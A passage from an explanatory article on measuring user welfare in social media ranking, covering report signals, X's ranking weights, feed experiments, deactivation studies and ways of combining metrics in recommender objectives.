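Reports can also increase when nothing is wrong with a post. Cunningham and colleagues say that users often report or block content to influence what other people see. They cite a 2019 study that found Twitter users doing this to help themselves or a cause.

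Such campaigns are more tempting if complaints count directly against an account. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) records that when Twitter published its code that year, outside researchers called Mysk claimed the code reduced an account's visibility based on blocks, mutes, abuse reports, spam reports and unfollows.

Platforms defend themselves by capping or normalising these signals, and some have explored trust scores for the people who report. Suppose that 300 accounts campaign against a harmless post with 600,000 views, while ten unconnected users report a scam with 2,000 views:

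| Method | Harmless post | Scam |
|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 300 | 10 |
| Count at most 20 reports per post | 20 | 10 |
| Reports per 10,000 views | 5 | 50 |
| Weight each report by the reporter's trust score | 3 | 6 |

The last row uses a trust score equal to the share of a user's past reports that reviewers upheld, assumed to be 1% for the campaigners and 60% for the others. In this example, the cap reduces the campaign's effect but still leaves the harmless post ahead. A cap could also hide the scale of a real emergency.

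A trust score based on upheld reports will be low for many sincere users if more than 90% of reported issues break no rule, as Bejar found at Facebook. The platform would then give the least attention to people whose problems its rules don't cover. It is safer to use reports to decide what human reviewers look at first. LinkedIn orders its review queue partly by user reports, so a false report might waste a reviewer's time but need not demote a post.

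Platforms can also look for agreement among different kinds of people. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook finding that negative reactions from a diverse set of users, totaled for each posting account, identified low-quality content. A like-minded group would find this pattern harder to fake than a high count.

### Predicting what people will dislike

Facebook also trained a "p(dislike)" model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. Answers to "worth your time" surveys improved by 3.3% relative to a control group, and answers on whether posts led to useful political discussions improved by 4.3%. The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

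These results are more convincing than a drop in dislikes would have been, because the survey answers come from a separate source. They suggest that the few people who click the X object to things many others don't value either. However, Cunningham and colleagues don't report the test's length or margins of error, and the results come from Facebook's internal documents.

### Why a report has such a large weight

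Twitter's 2023 ranking formula gave a predicted report a weight of −369, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its current working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026. A report now has a weight of −234.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
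|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Milder negative feedback | −74 | −31.2 (block) to −58.8 (mute) |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the new code, explains that the weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to the reports or likes a post has already received. Some users were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

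A report needs a large weight because its probability is usually tiny. Suppose a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of reporting it:

- like: 0.20 × 0.5 = +0.100
- report: 0.0005 × (−234) = −0.117

The two terms are close in size, with the risk of a report slightly outweighing the chance of a like. With a weight of −0.5, the report term would be −0.00025 and would have almost no effect.

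Because the formula uses predictions, a group of users can't subtract a fixed amount from a post's score by reporting it. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that coordinated reports could influence the model's training data or X's separate moderation systems. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X has kept some of these moderation systems private, including those that use its AI model Grok to predict rule violations.

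A large weight also magnifies prediction errors. If the model put the chance of a report at 0.10% instead of 0.05%, the post would lose another 0.117 points, as much as if the predicted chance of a like had fallen by 23 percentage points. Such errors are likely when the model has few reports to learn from.

The reporting form affects ranking in the same way. If an extra step in the form halves the number of reports, a model trained on the new data will learn to predict 0.025% instead of 0.05%, and the penalty will shrink from 0.117 to about 0.059. Posts that people object to will rank higher, even though people object to them as much as before. An operator that changes its form therefore also needs to check the weight.

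### Reading a change in the report rate

A sudden rise in reports is a good reason to investigate. The operator can check whether the reporting form or button has changed, whether the reports come from connected accounts, and what a sample of reported posts contains. If harm has increased, the operator can also use the reports to decide where to start looking.

A fall in reports is harder to interpret, but a randomised experiment helps. When both groups have the same form and button, the difficulty of reporting affects them about equally. The 1.75% drop in reports at TikTok, described earlier, is therefore better evidence of improvement than the same drop from one month to the next would be. But even in an experiment, a change that drives away the people most likely to report will also lower the rate.

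A low report rate doesn't show that users are well, because many block an account, close the app or give up on reporting. Some harms, such as spending too long on the app, also involve no single item to report.

Bejar recommends judging the reporting system by asking people who used it, "Did you get help with what you needed?" As the share who answer yes rises, the service may well receive more reports.

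## Testing whether a metric tracks welfare

Satisfaction can rise, visits can increase and reports can fall without users being better off. An operator can test whether a metric tracks welfare by changing its service for a random group of users, then measuring both the metric and the users' welfare over the following months. If the metric improves and welfare doesn't, the operator has little reason to optimise for the metric on users' behalf.

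### What the test involves

The operator randomly assigns users to the current version of the service or to a meaningfully different one, such as one with a different ranking formula. It records the candidate metric for both groups. After several months, it measures welfare with questions about mood, sleep or life satisfaction that are not used in the metric. Email is a better way to ask these questions because it also reaches people who have stopped using the service.

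Each experiment measures the change in the metric and the change in welfare. The two can move in the same direction by chance, so the operator has to repeat the test with different kinds of change to the system. If return rate rose in ten experiments, while welfare rose in five of them and fell in the other five, return rate would predict the direction of welfare no better than a coin toss, however precisely the operator measured it.

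Chance can also make a metric look better than it is. If one group happens to contain more cheerful people, it will score higher on both a satisfaction survey and a wellbeing survey, even if the new version has no effect. The operator can avoid this by splitting each group in half at random and measuring satisfaction in one half and wellbeing in the other. But this leaves fewer answers for each measure, and detecting small effects already requires very large samples.

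### Why a correlation across users is not enough

It would be much cheaper to survey users once and check whether those who score well on the metric also report higher wellbeing. The trouble is that users differ in ways that affect both. Suppose that half of a service's users are lonely:

| Group | Users | Return each week | Average wellbeing (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 500 | 400 (80%) | 50 |
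| Not lonely | 500 | 200 (40%) | 70 |

Even if returning has no effect on anyone's wellbeing, the users who return average 57, compared with 65 for those who don't, so the service appears to lower its regular visitors' wellbeing by eight points. Under that assumption, a new feature that raised the return rate of both groups by ten percentage points would not change anyone's wellbeing. A harmful service could also look beneficial if people with more free time were both happier and more active.

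*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people were paid to leave Facebook. The measured effect on wellbeing was far smaller than the correlation between Facebook use and wellbeing suggested. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem for platforms that use past data to estimate which ranking weights increase retention. The estimates are precise, but hidden differences between users and between sessions introduce bias that is hard to remove.

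### What Twitter's ranking gave people

Researchers can run part of the test without a platform's help. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed for 806 US users in February 2023. PNAS Nexus published the study in 2025.

Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the Twitter page while collecting the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated these tweets, about twenty in all, in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged whether it expressed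 hostility to the political group they opposed or the one they supported, and said how it made them feel about each group.

Because each person rated both sets, this design keeps differences between users from affecting the comparison. It also partly separates the algorithm's influence from the user's own choices, since the chronological set reflects whom that person chose to follow.

The table gives the algorithm's effect relative to chronological order, in standard deviations:

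| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
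| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad. They reasoned that platforms choose algorithms that keep users coming back, and that pleasant feelings would have that effect. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. This is a reason for caution about using return rate to measure welfare, because a feed tuned to retain people can do so while making them angrier.

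How well Twitter's algorithm performs depends on the metric. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the service with engagement ranking. The tweets the algorithm chose were only slightly better overall by participants' stated preferences, and the political tweets it chose were worse. An operator that looked only at the overall preference score would have missed the problem with political tweets.

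Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and readers felt happier.

Ranking tweets by readers' stated preferences made the feed more pleasant, mostly by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as under engagement ranking, and readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly. The feed may therefore also have become more one-sided. In a variation, the researchers used hostility to break ties between tweets that a participant liked equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

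The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. A real platform, with more posts to choose from, might find civil ones from opponents that people would welcome. The results could also partly reflect a general reaction to each tweet, since someone who dislikes a tweet may be more likely to call it angry. GPT-4, a language model, gave qualitatively similar results when it judged the tweet authors' emotions and hostility, so this is less of a worry for the content measures, but it could not check how readers felt.

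The audit also measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time. It shows that engagement and stated preference can favour different feeds, but it doesn't show which feed leaves people better off months later.

### Five rankings over six months

A larger experiment came closer to the full test. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. They assigned 9,386 users at random to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives:

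- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same, but also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced some political posts with posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
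- Add News inserted posts from 95 news sources with high reliability ratings and a range of political leanings.

The main aim was to reduce affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other. Participants rated their warmth towards each party's voters and how comfortable they were having friends from each. For each platform, they also answered the Neely Center's four questions, described earlier, about good and bad experiences in the past two weeks.

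The researchers measured wellbeing with the WHO-5 index, which asks how often in the past two weeks people have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found their daily life full of things that interest them. The index is a reasonably independent outcome because it doesn't mention social media, so people can't raise their score just by approving of the feed.

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between the parties, one part of the polarisation index, shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this change was not statistically significant by itself at the 5% level. The experience index worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. Wellbeing changed by −0.003, with a 95% margin of about ±0.037, which rules out an average gain or loss much larger than 0.04.

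The abstract describes the change as an increase in negative experiences, while the results section describes it as a reduction in positive ones. The combined index can't distinguish the two, since it would fall if either more people were upset or fewer people learned something.

Stray and colleagues report that daily use rose by 0.32 minutes on X but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit. These changes are roughly 11%, 7% and 11% of average use in the study. The paper presents the figures as the effect of all five rankings, but the supplement gives almost identical numbers for the two bridging rankings alone, without explaining why. A simple average of the five separate results would give a rise of only about 0.13 minutes on X, because Diverse Approval lowered daily use there by half a minute.

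The separate results show how little the measures agreed. In the table, an asterisk marks a result that is significant at the 5% level, and time is the total for the three platforms:

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Wellbeing (SD) | Time (minutes per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.06 |
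| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | −0.30* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.03 |

Add News reduced polarisation the most and also worsened experiences the most. A company that judged it by polarisation would launch it, while one that used the experience index as a guardrail would not. Both metrics could be accurate, since people may learn to dislike their opponents less through posts they don't enjoy reading. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that more news about the other side may just be "kind of a downer". Add News may also have displaced posts people valued. The summary also says the team had no real opportunity to test the rankings on users first.

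Time spent would have been a poor substitute for the experience index. Across the five rankings, those with more time spent tended to score worse on the index, with a correlation of about −0.76. With only five points, two unrelated measures would show a correlation that strong about one time in seven. Still, the results don't support treating extra minutes as evidence of a better feed.

The study was also limited to desktop browsers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Of the 9,386 participants, 3,739 answered the final survey, though the share who answered a follow-up survey did not differ significantly between the groups. Short surveys in the feed, meant to measure immediate feelings, showed no significant effects. The question about feeling angry, sad or disgusted received 2,297 answers, so these surveys could have detected only very large effects.

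### Satisfaction without a change in wellbeing

Facebook's 2018 ranking overhaul provides a test of a satisfaction metric. The new ranking favoured "meaningful social interactions", exchanges between people rather than passive viewing. Compared with a holdout group, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare the new ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues cite internal documents for both results.

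If the survey split people equally between the two groups, it would usually have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average effect on wellbeing was probably small. But the gain in satisfaction was also tiny. If 20% of people had previously been at the top level, a 0.5% relative increase would bring that to 20.1%. Satisfaction and wellbeing could still be related, and a change this small is not enough to predict what would happen to wellbeing if satisfaction rose substantially.

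A change can also reduce a specific harm without changing overall wellbeing. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing measures.

These results fit Cunningham and colleagues' rule of thumb that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move someone at the median ahead of only about 2% of other people.

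These experiments can't show that platforms have almost no influence on wellbeing. Most compare two versions of the same service, so a harm that both versions cause cancels out. If both feeds reduce users' sleep by half an hour, the difference in sleep between the two groups is zero.

As in the chronological-feed experiments, everyone else also keeps posting as before. Cunningham and colleagues note that many publishers report responding to ranking changes. If a platform adopted a less hostile ranking for everyone, politicians and journalists might change what they write. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits of their rankings, but their experiment could not test that.

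The same argument applies to benefits that the experiments don't capture, so a null result is weak evidence about the platform as a whole, in either direction.

### Paying people to leave

Deactivation studies address one of these gaps by comparing people who use a platform with people who don't. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Deactivation freed up about an hour a day for the average participant and improved subjective wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with the control group. Participants who deactivated also became less polarised, but knew less about current news.

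Many participants had demanded substantial payment to give up Facebook for a month. Yet several weeks after they were free to return, those who had deactivated were still using it over a fifth less than the control group. This suggests that some of their earlier visits were due to habit, or that they had underestimated how well they would manage without it. But most did go back, which is consistent with Facebook providing some real value.

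A larger study of about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users followed at the 2020 election. Allcott and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* that leaving Facebook for six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The comparison groups left for only the first week.

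The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no significant effect on wellbeing, but it could have missed a real one. If its rankings had improved wellbeing as much as leaving Instagram improved people's emotional state, the experiment would have detected the improvement only a little more than half the time. It would usually have missed an improvement half that size.

Deactivation reduced visits to zero, yet people felt slightly better on average, so return rate and welfare moved in opposite directions. If every visit had made their lives better, they should have felt worse. But this compares use with no use, and a ranking change that brings people back because the feed has become more useful could still raise both return rate and welfare. An operator would have to test that change directly.

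Participants also know they have left the platform, and many will have heard that social media is bad for them, so some may report feeling better because they expect to. In the 2018 study, participants' replies to brief text messages about how they felt at that moment showed a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. The ranking experiment had an advantage here because participants didn't know which version they had.

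### Wanting a product to disappear

When one person leaves Instagram, their friends usually stay, so they may miss invitations and jokes. A deactivation study therefore measures the benefit of leaving minus the loss from leaving without one's friends. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tried to separate the two in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a set of experiments with American college students.

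Researchers first measured how much money students would need to give up an app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much students would value a deactivation that included most of the other students at their university. Real payments could depend on the answers, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

| App | Leaving alone | Everyone leaving together |
|---|---|---|
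| TikTok | would need $59 | would pay $28 |
| Instagram | would need $47 | would pay $10 |

Each app looks valuable on the first measure, but the second shows that the average student would prefer it to disappear. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap, in which people use a product partly because life without it is worse while others still have it. The student in the earlier example, who keeps checking a class group chat, is in the same position.

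Return rate can't reveal such a trap, and satisfaction surveys may miss it too. A student can be satisfied with tonight's videos, given that classmates will discuss them tomorrow, and still wish that none of them had the app. The usual experiment also falls short, because it assigns individuals at random and doesn't change the app for the whole class at once. To measure the effect of a change on the whole group, an operator would have to assign entire schools, towns or circles of friends to one version or the other. This takes far more participants, since people in the same group resemble and influence one another.

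The dollar figures come from students putting a value on four weeks without two apps, and few of them had experienced everyone leaving at once. The amounts might be quite different for older users, or for a service that people mostly use alone. The change from needing payment to offering it matters more than either amount.

### Averages that hide harm

An average near zero can conceal serious harm to a few people. Suppose that a new ranking lowers the wellbeing of 5% of users by half a standard deviation and raises everyone else's by 0.02:

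0.05 × (−0.5) + 0.95 × 0.02 = −0.006 standard deviations

An experiment the size of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would not detect the harm. But if the operator could identify the people at risk and survey only them, it would need only about 63 people in each group to detect it reliably.

In the supplement to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the experience index fell by 0.050 standard deviations among participants who identified with or leaned towards the Democrats, and by a statistically insignificant 0.015 among the rest. News knowledge showed no significant change overall, but it fell by 0.147 among those who didn't lean Democratic. Stray and colleagues split eight survey outcomes by party, race and gender, so about one of the 24 comparisons would be expected to look significant by chance. It is better to test results like these in a new experiment before treating them as findings.

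An exploratory analysis in the 2020 deactivation study also found that people over 35 accounted for most of the improvement from leaving Facebook, and women under 25 for most of the improvement from leaving Instagram. An operator that tests return rate against average wellbeing might therefore reach a conclusion that is wrong for the users its platform affects most.

Age and gender are easy to record, but vulnerability often depends on what someone sees and what they are going through. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most viewers but harmful to someone with an eating disorder. They also describe work on YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce how much "unhealthy" content the most exposed 5% of users saw, rather than how much the average user saw. An operator can set such a target without knowing anyone's diagnosis, although exposure isn't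 the same as harm.

The average may also be misleading for people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Much research on short videos and ADHD has focused on problems with sleep and attention. But the 32 people with ADHD interviewed for *I've Become More Myself* described both benefits and difficulties from engaging with ADHD communities on the apps, which affected how they understood themselves, their emotional wellbeing and their relationships. A single wellbeing score could hide these mixed effects even within one person, if a gain in self-understanding offset a loss of sleep.

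Interviews can't show how common these experiences are or whether the videos caused them. A one-off survey comparing users with and without ADHD would have the same weakness as the comparison of lonely users with others, because people with ADHD might watch more and also sleep worse for reasons unrelated to the app. To isolate the app's effect, a study would need to randomly assign users within each group to different feeds.

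Much of the evidence that a metric tracks welfare would depend on self-report. Some people with ADHD have no diagnosis and so may not report having it, and anyone absorbed in a feed may misjudge how long they spent on it. Users' sense of what is normal may also shift, so someone who has slept badly for a year might report feeling normal. Logs can supplement these answers by showing, for instance, whether a new ranking increases use after midnight. But an app's own logs can't show whether a person who closed it went to sleep or opened another app.

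## Putting the metrics into the objective

Because no single metric tracks welfare closely, an operator usually has several imperfect ones, which may rank items differently. A feed needs a single order, so the operator has to decide how much each metric counts and at what point to apply it.

The examples below use items A and B from the start, plus an item C that few people click but most of those who click enjoy. The table gives the predictions for one showing of each item:

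| Item | pClick | pSatisfied | pReport |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.049 | 0.0002 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.0001 |

Here pSatisfied is the chance that the user clicks and is then satisfied. Among users who click, 30% are satisfied with A, 70% with B and 80% with C.

### Adding the metrics up

The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = pClick + *s* × pSatisfied − *r* × pReport

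The weights are exchange rates. With *r* = 20, the operator would give up 20 clicks to avoid one report.

| *s* | *r* | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.050 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.168 | 0.130 | B |
| 2 | 20 | 0.140 | 0.164 | 0.128 | B |
| 2 | 400 | −0.240 | 0.088 | 0.090 | C |

If reports have no weight, B scores higher than A once *s* reaches about 1.6. If satisfaction has no weight, B scores higher than A only when *r* is above 37.5. C scores highest only when the operator gives reports a great deal of weight.

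A weighted sum suits metrics that a model can predict for each item, when the operator is willing to trade one for another. But enough clicks can make up for any number of reports on an item. The sum also depends on calibration. If the satisfaction model's predictions are all twice as high as they should be, the effect is the same as doubling the satisfaction weight *s*.

Alibaba's shopping search avoids this problem by adding logarithms, as Zhang and colleagues describe:

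score = Σ *λₖ* × log(max(*xₖ*, ε))

Each *x* is a prediction, each *λ* is its weight, and ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the predictions. With equal weights on clicks and satisfaction, B again ranks first, with 0.07 × 0.049 = 0.0034 against 0.0030 for A and 0.0020 for C. Doubling every satisfaction prediction now leaves the order unchanged, and clicks can't make up for a near-zero chance of satisfaction. However, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2, so noisy predictions of rare events such as reports can have too much influence.

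### Acting only beyond a threshold

An operator that trusts only its satisfaction model's most confident predictions can give a fixed bonus to items above a threshold:

score = pClick + α, if the predicted share of satisfied clickers is at least *h*

score = pClick, otherwise

With α = 0.04 and *h* = 0.65, B and C get the bonus, and B ranks first with 0.11, ahead of A with 0.10 and C with 0.09. If the operator raises *h* to 0.75 to be stricter, B loses its bonus and drops to last place, and A, the least satisfying of the three, ranks first. Meta's system for boosting videos that people say they would return for has a similar jump at its upper threshold.

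Thresholds are better suited to vetoes. If the operator removes every item with a predicted report rate above 0.0005, A is removed no matter how many clicks it would get. But an item just below the limit receives no penalty.

### Setting a limit and finding its price

An operator may find it easier to choose a limit than a weight. Suppose it wants as many clicks as possible, with no more than five reports per 10,000 showings:

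maximise average pClick, subject to average pReport ≤ 0.0005

Over 10,000 showings, A alone would produce 1,000 clicks and ten reports, while B alone would produce 700 clicks and two reports. The best solution shows A 37.5% of the time and B 62.5%, which gives about 812 clicks and exactly five reports.

With hundreds of candidates for each request, the operator can't work this out by hand. It can instead put a price on reports, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and let the system adjust it:

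score = pClick − *λ* × pReport

new *λ* = old *λ* + step × (observed report rate − 0.0005), but never below zero

The penalty on reports rises while the feed's report rate is above the limit and falls while it is below it. Suppose the penalty starts at zero and the step size is 20,000. A ranks first initially and exceeds the limit by 0.0005, so the penalty rises by 10 each round. When it reaches 40, B overtakes A, the report rate drops to 0.0002, and the penalty falls by 6. The penalty then fluctuates around 37.5, where A and B tie, and A is shown three times out of every eight.

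The penalty per report also shows how much the operator gives up by keeping the limit. Here, allowing one more report would bring in 37.5 more clicks. If the operator maximises pClick + 2 × pSatisfied instead, the system chooses B, which gets only two reports per 10,000 showings, so the limit has no effect and the penalty is zero. Tightening the limit to 1.5 reports would force the system to show C half the time, and the penalty would rise to 380. No mix of these items could meet a limit below one report, so the penalty would keep rising.

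The result is still a weighted sum, but the operator chooses the limit and the system finds the weight. This is useful when the limit comes from outside, for instance from a law or a public promise. An operator can add more limits, such as a minimum for satisfaction, each with its own weight.

A limit is reliable only if the count it uses is reliable. If a longer reporting form halved the number of reports, the system could show A every time without breaking the limit. The limit also applies to an average, so an operator that can identify the users most at risk may want a separate limit for them.

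### Checking a metric only at launch

Answers about the whole service can't enter any of these formulas, but an operator can still use them as guardrails:

launch if the target metric improves and the guardrail metric falls by no more than a set tolerance

For a metric where lower is better, such as report rate, the tolerance limits the rise instead. Replacing B with A would raise clicks by 43% but increase reports fivefold, so the guardrail would block the launch.

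A guardrail doesn't improve the ranking itself, because the formula still doesn't include reports. It can also let through many small losses that show up only in a long-running holdout.

### Where the weights come from

The simplest way to choose weights is to try several. Four values of *s* and three of *r* make 12 combinations. Detecting a rise in next-day return from 40% to 40.1% takes 3.8 million users per group, so testing all 12 would take about 46 million. Comparing 11 new settings with the current one at 5% significance would also produce about one false alarm every two rounds, even if none of the settings had any effect. This example has only two weights, but X's formula covers fifteen actions, and trying three values for each would make over 14 million combinations.

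Operators can therefore test only a few settings near the current ones. Zhang and colleagues also say that the resulting weights are the same for all users. Their method trains a model to choose weights for each request based on the user and the search. Alibaba adds the resulting score to its existing formula as an extra term, without changing the old weights.

Another approach is to learn from past experiments. Suppose an operator has run three, with these changes per 1,000 showings:

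| Experiment | Clicks | Satisfied views | Reports | Return rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 2 | +10 | −5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | +10 | +2 | +0.5 | +0.02 |

In experiment 1, ten extra clicks raised the return rate by 0.05 points. In experiment 2, losing five satisfied views cancelled that gain, so each satisfied view is worth two clicks. In experiment 3, the extra clicks and satisfied views should have added 0.07 points, but the return rate rose by only 0.02. Half a report therefore lowered the return rate by 0.05 points, as much as ten clicks raise it. This gives *s* = 2 and *r* = 20, the weights used above. With dozens of experiments, a regression does the same calculation and averages out some of the noise.

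However, a small error could change this answer. If chance had made the result of experiment 2 +0.03 instead of zero, the same calculation would give *s* = 0.8 and *r* ≈ 15, and A would beat B. Errors of that size are common, because the standard error for next-day return is about 0.036 points even with 3.8 million users per group.

Past experiments also tend to make several small changes at once, so their results may not hold for a very different feed. Ordinary usage logs give more precise but biased estimates.

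The operator can also set the weights by explicit judgement, asking its staff, its users or an outside panel how many clicks they would give up to prevent one report. The answers will be rough, but people can at least see and dispute the reasoning.

No estimate can replace this judgement entirely. A perfect regression would find the weights that bring the most people back, but somebody must still decide that bringing people back is the right goal. The choice of terms matters too. In the formula above, with *s* = 2, a satisfied click earns 3 points and a disappointed click still earns 1. An operator that thinks disappointment wastes people's time could instead give satisfied clicks 1 point and disappointed ones −0.5:

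- A: 0.030 − 0.5 × 0.070 = −0.005
- B: 0.049 − 0.5 × 0.021 = 0.0385
- C: 0.040 − 0.5 × 0.010 = 0.035

C now comes close to B, and A is worse than showing nothing, although the predictions haven't changed.

### Rewarding whole sessions

All the formulas so far score items one at a time. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose a series of items that will earn the highest total reward:

total reward = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

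Each *r* is the reward at one step, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

This can change the winner without changing the reward. Suppose that users continue to another item 80% of the time after A, 90% after B and 92% after C. Ignoring *γ*, a feed that kept showing the same item would get 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.50 clicks per session from A, 0.70 from B and about 0.63 from C. B wins on clicks alone because more users leave after A. But if A were compelling enough to keep 90% of users going, it would get 1.0 clicks per session and win, so looking further ahead doesn't fix a reward that counts the wrong thing.

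*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender that assigns a reward of 1 point to a like and 0.1 to a full listen. With a discount factor of *γ* = 0.9, a like ten tracks later counts for about 0.35 points. The system scored better than conventional methods in estimates from a public dataset, but the researchers didn't test it on live users. It also counts only rewards within a session, so it can't account for whether users come back the next day.

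### Google's reward for satisfaction

Google has tested a satisfaction reward on live users. The idea dates back to at least 2021, when Xu, Badam and colleagues described it in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues report results from a large commercial platform in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, a paper for the 2025 ECML PKDD machine-learning conference.

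The team first compared behaviour with survey answers for more than two million interactions. Higher ratings usually came from people who had finished more of an item, but people who had finished the same share often gave very different ratings. Only about 2% of users responded to the survey, so the team trained a model to predict whether each user would give an item four or five stars. Because most answers were favourable, the model could have learned to predict satisfaction every time. The team therefore gave unfavourable answers three to five times as much weight, then recalibrated the predictions.

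The recommender used REINFORCE, an algorithm that raises the chance of choosing an item again by more when more reward followed it. Because the recommender learned from the logs of earlier systems, it had to correct for which items those systems had shown. If the new system would choose an item 6% of the time and the old one chose it 2% of the time, that example gets roughly three times the weight.

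The reward was:

reward = engagement × *p*, if *p* is above 0.75

reward = 0, otherwise

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the user is satisfied. In the three-item example, if the engagement is a click, the expected reward would be zero for A and B and 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040 for C. Without the threshold, the expected reward would be pSatisfied, and B would have the highest, at 0.049. The threshold can therefore favour an item that satisfies fewer people per showing.

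Even so, it worked better in Google's tests than multiplying by *p* alone, which reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. Christakopoulou and colleagues concluded that the system needed to distinguish more sharply between highly satisfying items and the rest. Most of Google's survey answers were favourable, so 0.75 may have been a less demanding standard there than in this example.

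The experiment ran for over a month on a fixed, randomly assigned set of user traffic. The control used the same algorithm but with a reward based only on engagement.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Five-star answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% |
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

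These effects are small, partly because the new reward trained only one of the systems that nominate candidates, and a separate model chose the final order. The two engagement measures come from a second model that also predicts survey answers. Its design and inputs differ from those of the satisfaction model in the reward, but any flaws in the survey would affect both. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are better evidence because the satisfaction model didn't use them. Christakopoulou and colleagues don't report whether users came back more often or whether their wellbeing changed.

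### Netflix's proxy rewards

Netflix has a direct financial interest in long-term satisfaction, because its members can cancel. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, described experiments that judged new algorithms mainly by member retention and medium-term engagement. Retention is still the company's "north star", according to Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, but they consider it impractical to optimise for retention alone. They instead train the recommender on a proxy reward, calculated from what a member does with each recommended title:

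reward = *f*(play, complete, thumbs-up)

Netflix improves this formula through what Pan and colleagues call reward engineering. The team forms a hypothesis about which behaviour indicates satisfaction, defines a new reward, trains a recommender on it, and runs an experiment on members.

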